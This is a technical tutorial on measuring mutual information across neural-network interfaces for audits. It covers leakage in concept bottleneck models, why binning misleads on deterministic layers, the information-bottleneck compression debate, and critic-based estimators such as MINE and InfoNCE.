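# Measuring how much information crosses a neural network's interfaces: estimators, proofs of their limits, and what an audit can show

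## Interfaces, mutual information and what an audit has to show

An interface is any place where one part of a neural network, or one whole network, passes values to another. Examples include a layer feeding the layer above it, an image network feeding a classifier, and a language model writing a message that a second model reads. Developers often make claims about what crosses an interface, for instance that a diagnostic classifier uses ten named clinical findings and nothing else from the x-ray. Mutual information, a quantity from information theory, is the standard measure of how much the values at an interface reveal about the input. It is therefore a natural way to check such claims, but it is hard to measure.

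Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, built a bird classifier around one such interface. A first network scores a photograph on 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as wing colour or beak shape. A single linear layer then uses the scores to pick one of 200 species. The photograph can affect the choice of species only through the scores, hence the name "concept bottleneck model".

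Counting gives a rough first estimate of how many bits about the photograph get through. Naming one species out of 200 takes at most log₂ 200 ≈ 7.6 bits, and 112 yes-or-no answers can hold at most 112 bits. But in two of the three training schemes that Koh and colleagues tried, the linear layer learns from logits, the real-valued scores that the model would otherwise convert into probabilities. At 32-bit precision, 112 logits can hold up to 3,584 bits. There is some reason to suspect that they carry more than the named attributes. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers directly on human annotations of the birds' attributes and reached at most 37.5% species accuracy, while the reported accuracy of widely used concept models is above 70% on the same photographs. The annotations are noisy (one crowd worker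 per image), so the gap alone doesn't prove that the logits carry extra information.

An auditor has to decide early which values to count as T, the values passed, and T must include everything the receiving part reads. In concept embedding models, a later variant of concept bottleneck models, the user sees one score per concept, but the label predictor reads a whole vector for each. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) describes other designs that add a side channel from the image straight to the label predictor. An audit of the displayed scores alone would miss any additional information carried by the vectors or the side channel.

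### Entropy, divergence and mutual information

Let X be the input, a random draw from a distribution p(x). Its entropy is the average uncertainty about the draw:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log p(x)

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithms are to base 2 and in nats when they are natural logarithms. One nat is about 1.44 bits. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit, and a uniform choice among n possibilities has log₂ n bits. A photograph drawn at random from the bird dataset, which holds 11,788 of them, therefore has 13.5 bits of entropy regardless of its pixel count, because 13.5 bits are enough to identify it within the dataset. Bird photographs in general have far more entropy. The number of bits that cross an interface is therefore defined only for a specified distribution of inputs.

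Conditional entropy is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, for an observer who has seen T, and mutual information is the difference that seeing T makes:

H(X|T) = −Σ p(x,t) log p(x|t)

I(X;T) = H(X) − H(X|T)

When X is discrete, the remaining uncertainty H(X|T) cannot be negative, so I(X;T) never exceeds H(X). Likewise, when T is discrete, I(X;T) never exceeds H(T).

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence gives a second route to the same number. It compares two distributions p and q over the same values:

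D(p‖q) = Σ p(z) log [p(z)/q(z)]

This is the average number of extra bits it costs to encode draws from p with a code designed for q. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise, and swapping p and q generally changes it. Mutual information is the divergence between the true joint distribution of X and T and the distribution they would have if they were unrelated:

I(X;T) = D(p(x,t) ‖ p(x)p(t))

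The mutual information I(X;T) is zero exactly when X and T are independent. For continuous variables, integrals replace the sums, and mutual information is still never negative, even though the corresponding entropies can be.

A toy version of the bird classifier, with four equally likely photographs and a single declared concept, shows the arithmetic.

| Photograph X | Probability | Species Y | Concept C: red wing? | Score T |
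|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1/4 | A | yes | 0.9 |
| x₂ | 1/4 | B | yes | 0.8 |
| x₃ | 1/4 | A | no | 0.1 |
| x₄ | 1/4 | B | no | 0.1 |

Before seeing the score, an observer has H(X) = log₂ 4 = 2 bits of uncertainty. A score of 0.9 or 0.8 identifies the photograph. A score of 0.1, which occurs half the time, leaves two candidates and so one bit of uncertainty. So H(X|T) = ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = 0.5, and I(X;T) = 1.5 bits, or 1.04 nats. The divergence formula gives the same result. Each row has joint probability 1/4, and the product p(x)p(t) is 1/16 in the first two rows and 1/8 in the last two. The base-2 logarithms of the ratios are therefore 2, 2, 1 and 1, and their average is 1.5.

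One theorem does much of the work in any audit. Suppose V depends on X only through T, as the output of a classifier does when T is all that it reads. The data processing inequality then states that

I(X;V) ≤ I(X;T)

No computation on T can add information about X. Rounding the toy scores at 0.5 turns them into the concept itself, which reduces the information from 1.5 bits to 1. A reversible change, such as multiplying every score by ten, doesn't change the amount. The inequality applies only if all the information the classifier receives about X passes through T. If there is a side channel around T, the classifier's output can hold more information about X than T does.

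### Everything, one property, or the undeclared remainder

I(X;T) measures all the information about the input that crosses the interface. It is the quantity to ask for if the worry is that someone who holds T could reconstruct the input, such as a patient's scan.

I(T;Y) measures how much information T carries about one label or property Y, which may be the species or something nobody meant to transmit. Since T comes from X alone, the data processing inequality gives I(T;Y) ≤ I(X;T). I(T;Y) also can't exceed the entropy of Y, which is often low. A perfect species classifier can't show that more than 7.6 bits crossed, even if thousands did. In the toy table, scores of 0.9 and 0.8 determine the species and a score of 0.1 leaves two species equally likely, so I(T;Y) = 0.5 bits.

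I(X;T|C) covers what crosses beyond the declared content C. It is the mutual information between X and T for an observer who already knows C:

I(X;T|C) = H(X|C) − H(X|T,C)

Knowing whether the wing is red leaves two candidate photographs, or one bit of uncertainty. The score removes that bit when the wing is red and none of it otherwise, so I(X;T|C) is 0.5 bits. This is the same half bit that reveals the species. The concept itself carries no information about the species in this table, because each species has one red-winged and one plain photograph. Rounding the score gives the right concept every time, so the score leaks information despite perfect concept accuracy. In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) argue more generally that training rewards each component for predicting its concept and does not penalise it for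 holding anything more, so in the worst case one component could encode the entire input. Their condition for a real bottleneck is that I(X;T|C) = 0 for each component and its concept.

Whenever T comes from X alone, the total splits exactly into a declared and an undeclared part:

I(X;T) = I(C;T) + I(X;T|C)

In the toy case this is 1.5 = 1 + 0.5. The declared part cannot exceed H(C), so I(X;T|C) ≥ I(X;T) − H(C), and an auditor who can prove that the total is large needs little extra work to prove a lower bound on leakage. If C consists of 112 yes-or-no concepts, H(C) is at most 112 bits, so proving that 500 bits cross also proves that at least 388 of them are undeclared. For the bird data the amount subtracted is even smaller. Koh and colleagues gave every training photograph of a species the same concept labels, by majority vote, so C defined that way has at most 200 possible values and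 an entropy of at most about 7.6 bits.

A positive I(X;T|C) does not by itself show that a model is defective. Espinosa Zarlenga calls a concept set complete when I(Y;X|C) ≈ 0, that is, when the image adds almost nothing about the label once the concepts are known. Most real concept sets are incomplete, so a model that passes on no information beyond the concepts loses accuracy. On this view, some leakage is benign. Whether or not one accepts that, the leakage has to be measured before anyone can decide what to do about it.

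### "At least b bits" and "at most b bits"

An audit report might defend a lower bound, "at least b bits cross", or an upper bound, "at most b bits cross". A lower bound on I(X;T|C) shows that a leak exists if b is above zero. An upper bound limits all leaks at once, including those nobody has thought to look for.

Lower and upper bounds need different evidence. One working decoder can support a lower bound because, by the data processing inequality, any information it recovers from T must already be in T. But a decoder's failure doesn't support an upper bound, since a better decoder may exist.

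Both claims rest on finite data, so both need a stated probability of being wrong. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) defines a high-confidence lower bound as a number B, computed from N samples, that is at or below the true mutual information with a probability of, say, 99%. The bound is distribution-free if this guarantee holds whatever distribution produced the samples. McAllester and Stratos prove that no distribution-free high-confidence lower bound can grow faster than the logarithm of N. A high-confidence upper bound is a number that the true value exceeds at most 1% of the time.

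Most estimators return a single figure with no guarantee about its error. Without that guarantee, an estimate of 3 bits is compatible with a true value of 0 bits or 300. For example, if x and t are unrelated real numbers and we sample 1,000 pairs with no repeated values, each t appears with exactly one x in the table of observed frequencies. The mutual information computed from that table is log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, although the true value is zero.

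Errors in the other direction are just as easy to make. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, measure leakage about the label, I(Y;T|C), as H(Y|C) − H(Y|T,C). They train one classifier to predict Y from C and another to predict it from T and C, and use the average log loss of each in place of the entropy. A few of their estimates on synthetic data were negative, which is impossible for mutual information. This can happen because expected log loss, or cross-entropy, is never lower than the entropy it replaces, so each term is too high by an unknown amount. The difference overstates the leak if the first classifier fits worse and understates it if the second does. McAllester and Stratos concede that an estimator of their own, which also subtracts one cross-entropy from another, may work well in practice but is guaranteed to be neither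 an upper nor a lower bound.

An estimator's reputation also cannot guarantee its accuracy in an audit, because a good record on one kind of data is weak evidence about the error on another. Foresti, Franzese and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation*, tested several families of estimators on synthetic and image data for which they knew the true mutual information. Each family performed best on some of the data.

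Whether an audit needs a lower or an upper bound on the information crossing an interface depends on who carries the burden of proof. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, treat an audit as a hypothesis test in which the null hypothesis works like a legal presumption, so whoever disputes it must provide the evidence. If the rules presume that an interface leaks no more than the permitted level, the auditor must prove a lower bound above that level. If they presume that it leaks more, the developer must prove an upper bound at or below that level, which no number of failed attacks can establish.

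### What the auditor has to work with

Which of these proofs is possible depends on the auditor's access. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) distinguish black-box access, where the auditor submits queries and observes outputs, from white-box access to weights, activations and gradients, and from access to the code, data and documentation around the model. They want auditors to state which kinds of access they had, because a clean result is weaker evidence when the auditor had less access.

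An auditor is in the weakest position when they have only a log of N pairs (x, t) and no way to generate more. *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (Poole, Ozair and colleagues, 2019) describes this as the typical case in practice, where the underlying distributions are unknown. The logarithmic limit of McAllester and Stratos then applies in full. An auditor who sees only the model's final outputs, and never T, is worse off in one respect. By the data processing inequality, the information about X in those outputs gives only a lower bound on I(X;T).

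With the weights, an auditor can run the network on any input and read T directly. If the interface adds random noise of a known form, the weights also supply p(t|x), the distribution of the passed values for each input. Poole and colleagues show that an upper bound then follows, for any distribution q over T that the auditor cares to pick:

I(X;T) ≤ average over x of D(p(t|x) ‖ q(t))

Ordinary layers add no noise, however, and for real-valued T without noise the right-hand side is infinite.

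Control of the inputs helps with the lower bound. An auditor who draws the inputs from a list of their own knows H(X) exactly, and for any decoder q that assigns probabilities to the candidates,

I(X;T) ≥ H(X) + average of log q(x|t)

With a million equally likely inputs, H(X) is 19.9 bits. If a decoder always gives the true input a probability of one half, at least 18.9 bits must have crossed the interface. Poole and colleagues give the formula for this bound and point out that it usually can't be computed because H(X) is unknown. An auditor who chooses the inputs knows H(X). Cen and Alur argue that every auditor should at least have the right to submit queries of their own choice.

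Some systems also report the probabilities they assigned to their own outputs, which Cen and Alur class as gray-box access. Such access matters most when one language model passes text to another. A language model writes a message one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the product of the token probabilities is p(t|x) for the whole message. If the operator samples from the probabilities it reports, the auditor knows the noise at the interface exactly and can apply the upper bound without seeing the weights.

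## Deterministic networks and what binning measures instead

An ordinary network layer adds no noise, so a given input produces the same values every time. At such a deterministic interface, I(X;T) is usually either infinite or a constant that depends only on the inputs. Researchers have nonetheless published many plots showing the estimated information about the input rising and falling as a network trains. The best-known came from binning, a method that sorts each activation into one of a few intervals and counts the results. Binning gives a finite number that changes with the weights, but the number reflects how spread out the activations are at the chosen interval width.

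### Why the true value is infinite or constant

Suppose T = f(X) for a fixed function f, and X takes finitely many values. Anyone who knows x also knows t, so H(T|X) = 0. Mutual information is symmetric in its two arguments, which gives

I(X;T) = H(T) − H(T|X) = H(T)

If f maps different inputs to different values, T identifies X completely and H(T) equals H(X). H(X) doesn't depend on the network's weights, so the weights can change I(X;T) only by giving different inputs exactly the same values at the interface.

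Collisions are rare when the activation function is strictly monotone, meaning that its output always rises when its input does, as with tanh or the sigmoid. Two inputs then collide at a layer only if they produce the same weighted sum at every neuron in it, and random real-valued weights satisfy such equations with probability zero. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2019), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, conclude that I(X;T) stays at H(X) for all but a negligible set of weights. A narrow layer makes no difference, because even a single real-valued neuron can take 4,096 different values for 4,096 different inputs. (Language models also appear to give distinct prompts distinct internal states.)

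On a data set of N distinct, equally likely inputs, I(X;T) is therefore log N at every such layer, both before and after training.

The bird classifier shows how little an auditor learns from this. If the 11,788 photographs are equally likely and no two receive exactly the same 112 logits, I(X;T) is 13.5 bits. The concept labels account for at most 7.6 bits, so at least 5.9 undeclared bits cross the interface. This bound is correct, but it would be the same for a network with random weights or for a model whose logits matched the declared concepts except for some variation in the seventh decimal place, so it can't be used to distinguish harmful models from harmless ones.

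Measuring information about a label is no more helpful. If T identifies X within the data set, then I(T;Y) = I(X;Y) for every property Y, such as the species, the photographer or the time of day. T then contains all the information X has about Y, even if no classifier could realistically extract Y from T.

With continuous inputs, the mutual information is infinite. Let X be uniform between 0 and 1 and let T be a strictly increasing function of X. Divide the range of X into 2^k equal intervals. Identifying the interval that contains X takes k bits, and T determines the interval, so by the data processing inequality I(X;T) is at least k bits. This holds for every k, so I(X;T) is infinite.

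*Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle* (Amjad and Geiger, 2018) proves more generally that I(X;T) is infinite at every hidden layer for almost every choice of weights, if the input distribution has a continuous part and the activation function meets one of two conditions. Either the function is smooth with a positive slope everywhere, like tanh and the sigmoid, or it stretches and shrinks distances only by bounded factors, like the leaky ReLU. The theorem also covers layers wider than the input, where T occupies only a lower-dimensional surface within the space of possible activations.

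The theorem doesn't cover step functions or the ordinary ReLU, which outputs max(0, x). A step function has only a few possible outputs, and a ReLU maps every negative sum to zero, so both can merge whole regions of inputs and leave I(X;T) finite. Digital photographs are also discrete, since each pixel takes one of finitely many values. If a network keeps them all distinct, I(X;T) is the entropy of photographs in general, which nobody knows and doesn't depend on the network.

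Amjad and Geiger write that when the true mutual information is infinite, an estimate from samples reveals more about the estimator and the data set than about the mutual information. They also show that mutual information does not measure how easily the class can be read from T. In one example, two networks sort the same inputs into two classes. The first puts one class below ½ and the other above it, while the second places the classes in alternating intervals. I(X;T) and I(T;Y) are the same for both networks, but a single threshold separates the classes only in the first.

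### Binning, step by step

Binning starts from a record of a layer's activations on N inputs. Choose a range for the neurons, such as −1 to 1 for tanh, and cut it into m equal intervals, or bins. Replace each activation with the number of the bin it falls into. A layer of d neurons then gives a list of d bin numbers for each input, and each possible list is one cell in a grid of m^d cells. Count the inputs in each cell and divide by N to get p(b), the share of inputs in cell b. Then apply the entropy formula:

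H(Bin(T)) = −Σ p(b) log p(b)

The input determines the cell, so H(Bin(T)|X) is zero and H(Bin(T)) equals I(X;Bin(T)). To get the information about a label, one repeats the count within each class and subtracts the average within-class entropy from H(Bin(T)).

Bin width can greatly change the estimate. Suppose a layer has one tanh neuron and there are 4,096 equally likely inputs. Half the inputs give activations evenly spaced between −0.905 and −0.895, and the other half give activations evenly spaced between 0.895 and 0.905. No two activations coincide, so I(X;T) is log₂ 4,096 = 12 bits.

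| Number of bins from −1 to 1 | Bin width | Occupied bins | Inputs in each | H(Bin(T)) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 4,096 | 0 bits |
| 30 | 0.067 | 2 | 2,048 | 1 bit |
| 1,600 | 0.00125 | 16 | 256 | 4 bits |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000002 | 4,096 | 1 | 12 bits |

By the data processing inequality, H(Bin(T)) never exceeds I(X;T) for the same set of inputs, so each figure in the last column is a lower bound on I(X;T). The bound has little use, though, because an auditor who knows that no inputs collide already knows that I(X;T) is 12 bits. Reaching log N with very fine bins doesn't confirm a measurement either, since a table of unrelated numbers also gives log N.

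A low binned value can't justify an upper bound on the information in the activations. The estimate in the 30-bin row is one bit, but the other eleven bits are still there, and the receiving part of the network may use them. If the next layer subtracts 0.9 and multiplies the result by 200, it spreads the upper cluster across the whole range from −1 to 1. A developer could hide information from a 30-bin audit by encoding it in the third decimal place of the activations.

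Rescaling also changes the result. If 4,096 activations are spread evenly from −1 to 1, 30 bins give about 4.9 bits. Dividing every activation by 100 puts them all in the two bins on either side of zero, which gives 1 bit. The mutual information is 12 bits in both cases because division by 100 is reversible.

The number of neurons also matters. A layer of d neurons with m bins each has m^d cells, so H(Bin(T)) can't exceed d log m, and it can't exceed log N either. Inputs have to share cells when there are few neurons and wide bins, but they rarely do when there are many neurons, even with only two bins per neuron. Goldfeld and colleagues used two bins per neuron on a convolutional network that classifies handwritten digits from MNIST. For every layer, throughout training, H(Bin(T)) was about 9.21 nats, the natural logarithm of the number of images they used (10,000).

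Because of this dependence on width, binned values can break the data processing inequality. Geiger (2020), in *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers*, describes a network whose third hidden layer has two neurons and whose fourth has twelve. The fourth layer receives only the third layer's output, so it can't contain more information about the input, yet its binned value was higher throughout training. This doesn't violate the inequality itself, because the fourth layer is computed from the third layer's exact activations, and the third layer's binned activations don't determine the fourth's. An auditor who sees this pattern in estimates can be sure that they aren't the true mutual information.

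### The dispute over compression

Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) made binning prominent with *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*. They worked from the information bottleneck, a theory in which a good representation keeps the input X's information about the label Y and discards the rest. They wanted to see whether networks do this as they learn.

Their task had 12 binary inputs, which make 4,096 equally likely patterns, and one binary label. The main network was fully connected, with layers of 12, 10, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 2 tanh neurons. They divided each neuron's output range, from −1 to 1, into 30 bins, computed how much information each layer carried about the input and about the label, and repeated the calculation for 50 random initialisations. They plotted the two quantities against each other for each layer, in what they called the information plane.

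The plots showed two phases. Over the first few hundred passes through the training data (epochs), the layers gained information about the label. Over the thousands of epochs that followed, they slowly lost information about the input. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby called the second phase compression and attributed it to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, which updates the weights on small random batches. They believed compression was largely why deep networks do not overfit.

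The degeneracy argument rules out the literal reading of these plots. The inputs were 4,096 distinct patterns and the activation function was strictly monotone, so the mutual information was 12 bits at each hidden layer throughout training, apart from any collisions that rounding caused. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby recognized part of this problem in the same paper. They note that mutual information is insensitive to the complexity of a deterministic function and propose adding small amounts of noise as the cure, but the hidden layers they measured had no noise.

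Saxe, Dapello and Kolchinsky (2018), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, reran the experiment with the original code and reproduced the two phases. Then they replaced tanh with ReLU. Because ReLU has no upper limit, they divided the range up to the largest activation reached during training into 100 bins. Information about the input then rose steadily in every ReLU layer. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) describes a similar contrast from Saxe et al.'s appendix, between soft-sign, which flattens out at both ends, and soft-plus, which flattens out at one.

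To explain the difference, Saxe and colleagues studied a single neuron that multiplies a normally distributed input by a weight w and applies tanh. They sorted its outputs into 30 bins. When w is near zero, all the activations are near zero and occupy few bins. As w grows, they spread out and the entropy rises. When w is very large, tanh pushes nearly all of them into the two end bins, close to −1 and 1, and the entropy drops towards 1 bit. Training tends to increase the weights, so the binned entropy of a tanh network that starts with small weights rises and then falls. With ReLU, half of the inputs give zero and the outputs for the other half spread out further as w grows, so the binned entropy keeps rising.

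They also tested the rest of the theory. When they trained on the full data set at every step, which removes the randomness, tanh networks compressed about as much as before. They found networks that generalised well without compressing and networks that compressed while overfitting badly. In a task where some inputs were irrelevant to the label, the hidden layers lost information about those inputs while learning the task rather than in a later phase.

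According to Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen's *Information Bottleneck* (2021), Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby replied on the conference's public review forum that their critics "don't know how to estimate mutual information correctly", and presented a ReLU network that showed both phases. Saxe and colleagues then tried two more estimators, one based on kernel densities and one on nearest neighbours, and still found no compression in ReLU networks.

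Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019), in *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, thought the bins were at fault. They found that the largest activation in a ReLU network can differ by a factor of 100 between layers and epochs. If one fixed range is used throughout, all the activations in a layer with small values may fall in the lowest bin. They therefore set new bin edges for every layer at every epoch, with the same number of distinct activation levels in each bin.

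With these adaptive bins, results varied with the random starting weights. Some ReLU networks compressed, some gained information, and some did not change. The average over 50 initialisations was almost flat. Several other activation functions without an upper limit showed compression on average, which counts against the claim that compression requires saturation at both ends. ReLU networks trained with L2 regularisation, a penalty on large weights, also compressed on average, and *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) cites a similar finding for weight decay on MNIST. Chelombiev and colleagues found that only compression in the last layer was associated with better generalisation.

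Adaptive bins remove the effect of overall scale, since doubling every activation in a layer doubles the bin edges too. But the bins are narrower where activations cluster, which Geiger finds makes the results particularly difficult to interpret. The bins also change during training, so values from different epochs are hard to compare.

Geiger's review lists 20 studies of this kind. According to his table and Lorenzen and colleagues' summary of it, six reported compression, five reported none and nine had mixed results. Geiger's explanation is that many of these studies used different estimators and so measured different quantities, even when their plots had the same axis labels. Results from different estimators therefore neither confirm nor contradict one another. He finds that most of the reported compression is compatible with a geometric change, in which the activations shrink towards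 a point or gather into clusters. He thought the evidence against a causal link between compression and generalisation was stronger than the evidence for one, partly because some wide and convolutional networks keep nearly every input distinct and still reach state-of-the-art accuracy.

The review also checks an estimate against the classifier's accuracy, which any auditor can do. One study estimated that the last layer of an MNIST classifier held about 1 bit of information about the digit, although the classifier was right 96.93% of the time. Fano's inequality, which relates a classifier's error rate to the remaining uncertainty about the label, requires at least about 3 bits for that accuracy on ten equally common digits, so the estimate was far too low. The study used kernel density estimation, which places a small Gaussian around each activation. Geiger suspects that the Gaussians, whose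 width plays the same role as bin width, were too wide.

### Noise inside the network

The binned values in these experiments still moved in a regular way during training, and Goldfeld and colleagues wanted to know what was driving them. They built networks in which the mutual information is finite and does depend on the weights. Each hidden layer adds Gaussian noise to its output before passing it on:

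T = f(previous layer) + Z, where every neuron's noise in Z has standard deviation β

The noise is present in both training and use, so it is part of the next layer's input. Two activations much closer together than β are practically indistinguishable to that layer, so training can destroy information by moving activations closer together.

The noise adds few errors if β is small. On MNIST, the deterministic network made 50 errors on average. The noisy versions made 50 at β = 0.05, 51 at β = 0.1 and 86 at β = 0.2, but 2,200 at β = 0.5. The internal activations also stayed similar to the deterministic network's at low noise levels.

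Goldfeld and colleagues know the noise distribution exactly and use it to estimate the information. They run the data through the network, record the layer's output before its own noise is added, and place a Gaussian of width β at each recorded point. The entropy of this mixture approximates the entropy of T. They then run a single input many times, with fresh noise in the earlier layers, and do the same to estimate the entropy of T for that input. To estimate I(X;T), they average these single-input entropies over the inputs and subtract the average from the entropy of T.

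Unlike binning, this method has a proven error bound. If the layer's outputs before noise lie between −1 and 1, the average absolute error with n samples is at most

[8c^d + d log(1 + 1/β²)] / (4√n)

where d is the number of neurons and c is a known constant. More noise makes the task easier because it smooths the distribution. The term c^d grows exponentially with the width of the layer, and the authors cite a proof that any good estimator of the underlying entropy needs exponentially many samples too. For an error of about 0.8 on one of their small networks, the bound asks for 4 billion samples. They used 4 million, having found that adding more didn't change the result. That is a reasonable check, but the figures they plotted don't carry the theorem's guarantee.

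A one-neuron example shows how the noisy quantity changes as activations separate and merge. Four inputs, −3, −1, 1 and 3, pass through a tanh neuron with noise level β = 0.01, and only the input 3 belongs to the second class. The weight starts at zero, so all four activations coincide and no information gets through. As the weight grows, the activations separate and the information rises. Then tanh saturates for the three inputs of the first class. Their activations merge in two steps, at around 1,000 and 10,000 epochs, and the information falls each time. Once they have merged completely, T identifies only the class, which carries 0.81 bits because one class has three of the four inputs. With much more noise, the three inputs are never distinguishable, so the information only rises as the classes move apart. Whether compression appears therefore depends on the noise level, even for the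 same task and neuron.

The same thing happened in a noisy version of the network that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby used. With tanh and β = 0.005, the information in the fifth layer rose until about epoch 28 and began to fall around epoch 80, as activations from the same class started to cluster. Goldfeld and colleagues then added a penalty that keeps the weight matrices close to orthonormal, which prevents most neurons from saturating. The clusters didn't form and the compression almost disappeared, but test accuracy rose from 97% to 98%. In the network without the penalty, the test loss began to climb at around epoch 3,200 while two of the layers were still compressing. These runs are a counterexample to the idea that a network generalises because it compresses.

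The ReLU results fit the same account. A ReLU maps negative sums to zero, which tends to lower the information, but positive activations can move apart without limit, which tends to raise it. In the noisy ReLU network, the two effects roughly cancelled, and the curve stayed nearly flat.

For each noisy network, Goldfeld and colleagues also computed H(Bin(T)) with bins ten times as wide as β. Its values differed from their estimates of I(X;T), but the two curves rose and fell together. In a deterministic network, I(X;T) can't change but H(Bin(T)) can, and they conclude that the earlier experiments had been tracking clustering. They recommend binning for that purpose because it takes little compute. In wide layers, binning fails to track clustering too, because almost every input falls in its own bin. In the convolutional MNIST network, they could detect clustering only by binning neurons individually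 or by comparing pairwise distances between activations.

Adding noise to a copy of a deterministic network's activations gives a finite answer, but it describes a noisy interface that the network doesn't have. The answer also depends on the auditor's choice of noise level β, just as a binned value depends on the bin width. Saxe and colleagues point out that two networks can compute exactly the same function but differ in how well their internal values withstand such noise, so an auditor could rank one as leakier than the other even though their outputs are identical. The measurement applies to the real network only if its receiving part also gets the noisy activations.

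### Exact values in quantised networks

Real networks have limited precision because computers round. A 32-bit number can take at most 2³² values, so every activation is already discrete, and an analyst can in principle compute its mutual information with the data exactly. Lorenzen and colleagues did this and found almost no loss of information between layers at 32 bits, as expected from the degeneracy argument.

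They therefore made the rounding coarser and trained the network with it in place, as engineers do to shrink models for phones. After each layer, the network rounds every activation to one of 2^k evenly spaced levels between the smallest and largest activations the layer has produced in that epoch, and passes on only the rounded value. The analyst computes I(X;T) by counting how many inputs lead to each combination of rounded values and applying the entropy formula.

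The calculation is the same as in binning, but here the next layer reads the rounded values and nothing else. No finer variation remains that the count could miss, so H(T) is the exact mutual information for the set of inputs. The values of d units with m states each form at most m^d combinations, which gives

I(X;T) = H(T) ≤ d log m

With 8-bit rounding, m is 256 and the cap is 8 bits per unit. This cap also holds for inputs outside the data set. Three such units have 16.8 million possible combinations, more than enough to give each of 4,096 inputs a different one.

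Lorenzen and colleagues trained 8-bit versions of the disputed network 50 times with tanh and 50 times with ReLU. With both functions, the output layer first gained information about the label and then lost information about the input. With tanh, the last hidden layer also compressed, while the earlier hidden layers stayed almost constant. With ReLU, no hidden layer compressed. So some compression is real in a network that rounds, and it depends on the activation function, which means that binning doesn't fully explain the disagreement between Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby and their critics. Lorenzen and colleagues admit that they had hoped to settle the controversy but didn't.

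They also repeated the original binning on ordinary networks with 30, 100 and 256 bins, and the results varied widely with the number of bins. For ReLU with 30 bins, the estimates violated the data processing inequality. Rounding to 4 bits during training produced plots much like the binned ones, but those networks fitted the data less well. This suggests that coarse bins ignore distinctions that an ordinary network needs to fit the data.

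Exact computation is also limited on larger tasks, where the data are only a sample of the possible inputs. The toy problem has only 4,096 possible inputs, so 12 bits is the true maximum. For N sampled images, the exact value can't exceed log N, however much the network would reveal about other images. On MNIST, Lorenzen and colleagues got informative curves only when the network included a layer of two neurons, which limited its accuracy to about 90%. Wider networks scored above 95%, but their exact information, even with 8-bit rounding, was at its maximum in every layer but the last.

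## Neural estimators that train a critic

Binning fails in wide layers because almost every input falls in a cell of its own. Instead of using cells, neural estimators train a network, the critic, to tell which values at the interface came from which input, and they turn its scores into an estimate of I(X;T). They can handle images and text. The result is a lower bound on the mutual information only when the averages are exact over the whole distribution. An estimate from a finite sample can be well above the true value, although papers often describe it as a lower bound.

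### Reading a bound off the scores

The estimator starts with a list of true pairs (x, t), where t is the value the network passed on for input x, and then shuffles the t's among the x's. The true pairs are draws from p(x,t), and the shuffled pairs are draws from p(x)p(t). Mutual information is the divergence between these two distributions, so a good critic can distinguish them better when mutual information is higher. If X and T are independent, shuffling doesn't change the distribution, and no critic can beat chance.

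The critic gives each pair a score f(x,t). For any critic at all, the Donsker–Varadhan (DV) bound says that, in nats,

I(X;T) ≥ (mean of f over true pairs) − log(mean of e^f over shuffled pairs)

Dividing e^f by its mean over shuffled pairs and multiplying the result by p(x)p(t) gives a probability distribution g(x,t), which is in effect an estimate of the joint distribution. The right-hand side of the bound equals I(X;T) − D(p(x,t)‖g(x,t)). A divergence is never negative, so the right-hand side never exceeds I(X;T). It equals I(X;T) when f is the logarithm of p(x,t)/[p(x)p(t)], plus any constant.

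In the toy bird table, a perfect critic gives weight 4 to x₁ with 0.9 and to x₂ with 0.8, weight 2 to x₃ or x₄ with 0.1, and weight 0 to every other combination. The mean base-2 logarithm of the weights over true pairs is 1.5. The mean weight over shuffled pairs is 1, whose logarithm is 0, so the bound equals the exact 1.5 bits. A cruder critic might check only whether a red wing goes with a high score, giving weight 2 to pairs that fit and 0 to the rest. Its bound of 1 bit is valid but misses the half bit that leaks the species.

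Belghazi, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *Mutual Information Neural Estimation*, turned the DV bound into a training procedure called MINE. Each step takes a batch of true pairs, shuffles the t's, computes the DV expression from the two sets of scores, and adjusts the critic to raise the result. The gradient from a small batch is biased because it divides by the batch's own mean weight, so MINE divides by a moving average over recent batches instead. On correlated Gaussian variables with 20 dimensions each, MINE came closer to the true values than a nearest-neighbour estimator did. Belghazi and colleagues also give a theorem on how many samples are enough, but it contains an error. MINE is also used outside machine learning. *Informational blueprints reveal condition-dependent gene regulatory architectures* (2026) applies it to gene expression because it works on continuous values without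 bins.

### NWJ, InfoNCE and the log K ceiling

The NWJ bound, named after Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan, replaces the logarithm in the DV bound with a straight line that is never below it, using log z ≤ z/e:

I(X;T) ≥ (mean of f over true pairs) − (mean of e^(f−1) over shuffled pairs)

For the same critic, the NWJ bound is never higher than the DV bound. But it contains only plain means, which sample averages estimate without bias, so if the critic is fixed in advance and the pairs are fresh, the expected value of the NWJ estimate is at or below I(X;T). The estimate has high variance, however.

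InfoNCE, which came from work on learning representations, uses a batch of K true pairs and scores each x against every t in the batch:

I(X;T) ≥ mean of log [ e^f(xᵢ,tᵢ) / ((1/K) Σⱼ e^f(xᵢ,tⱼ)) ]

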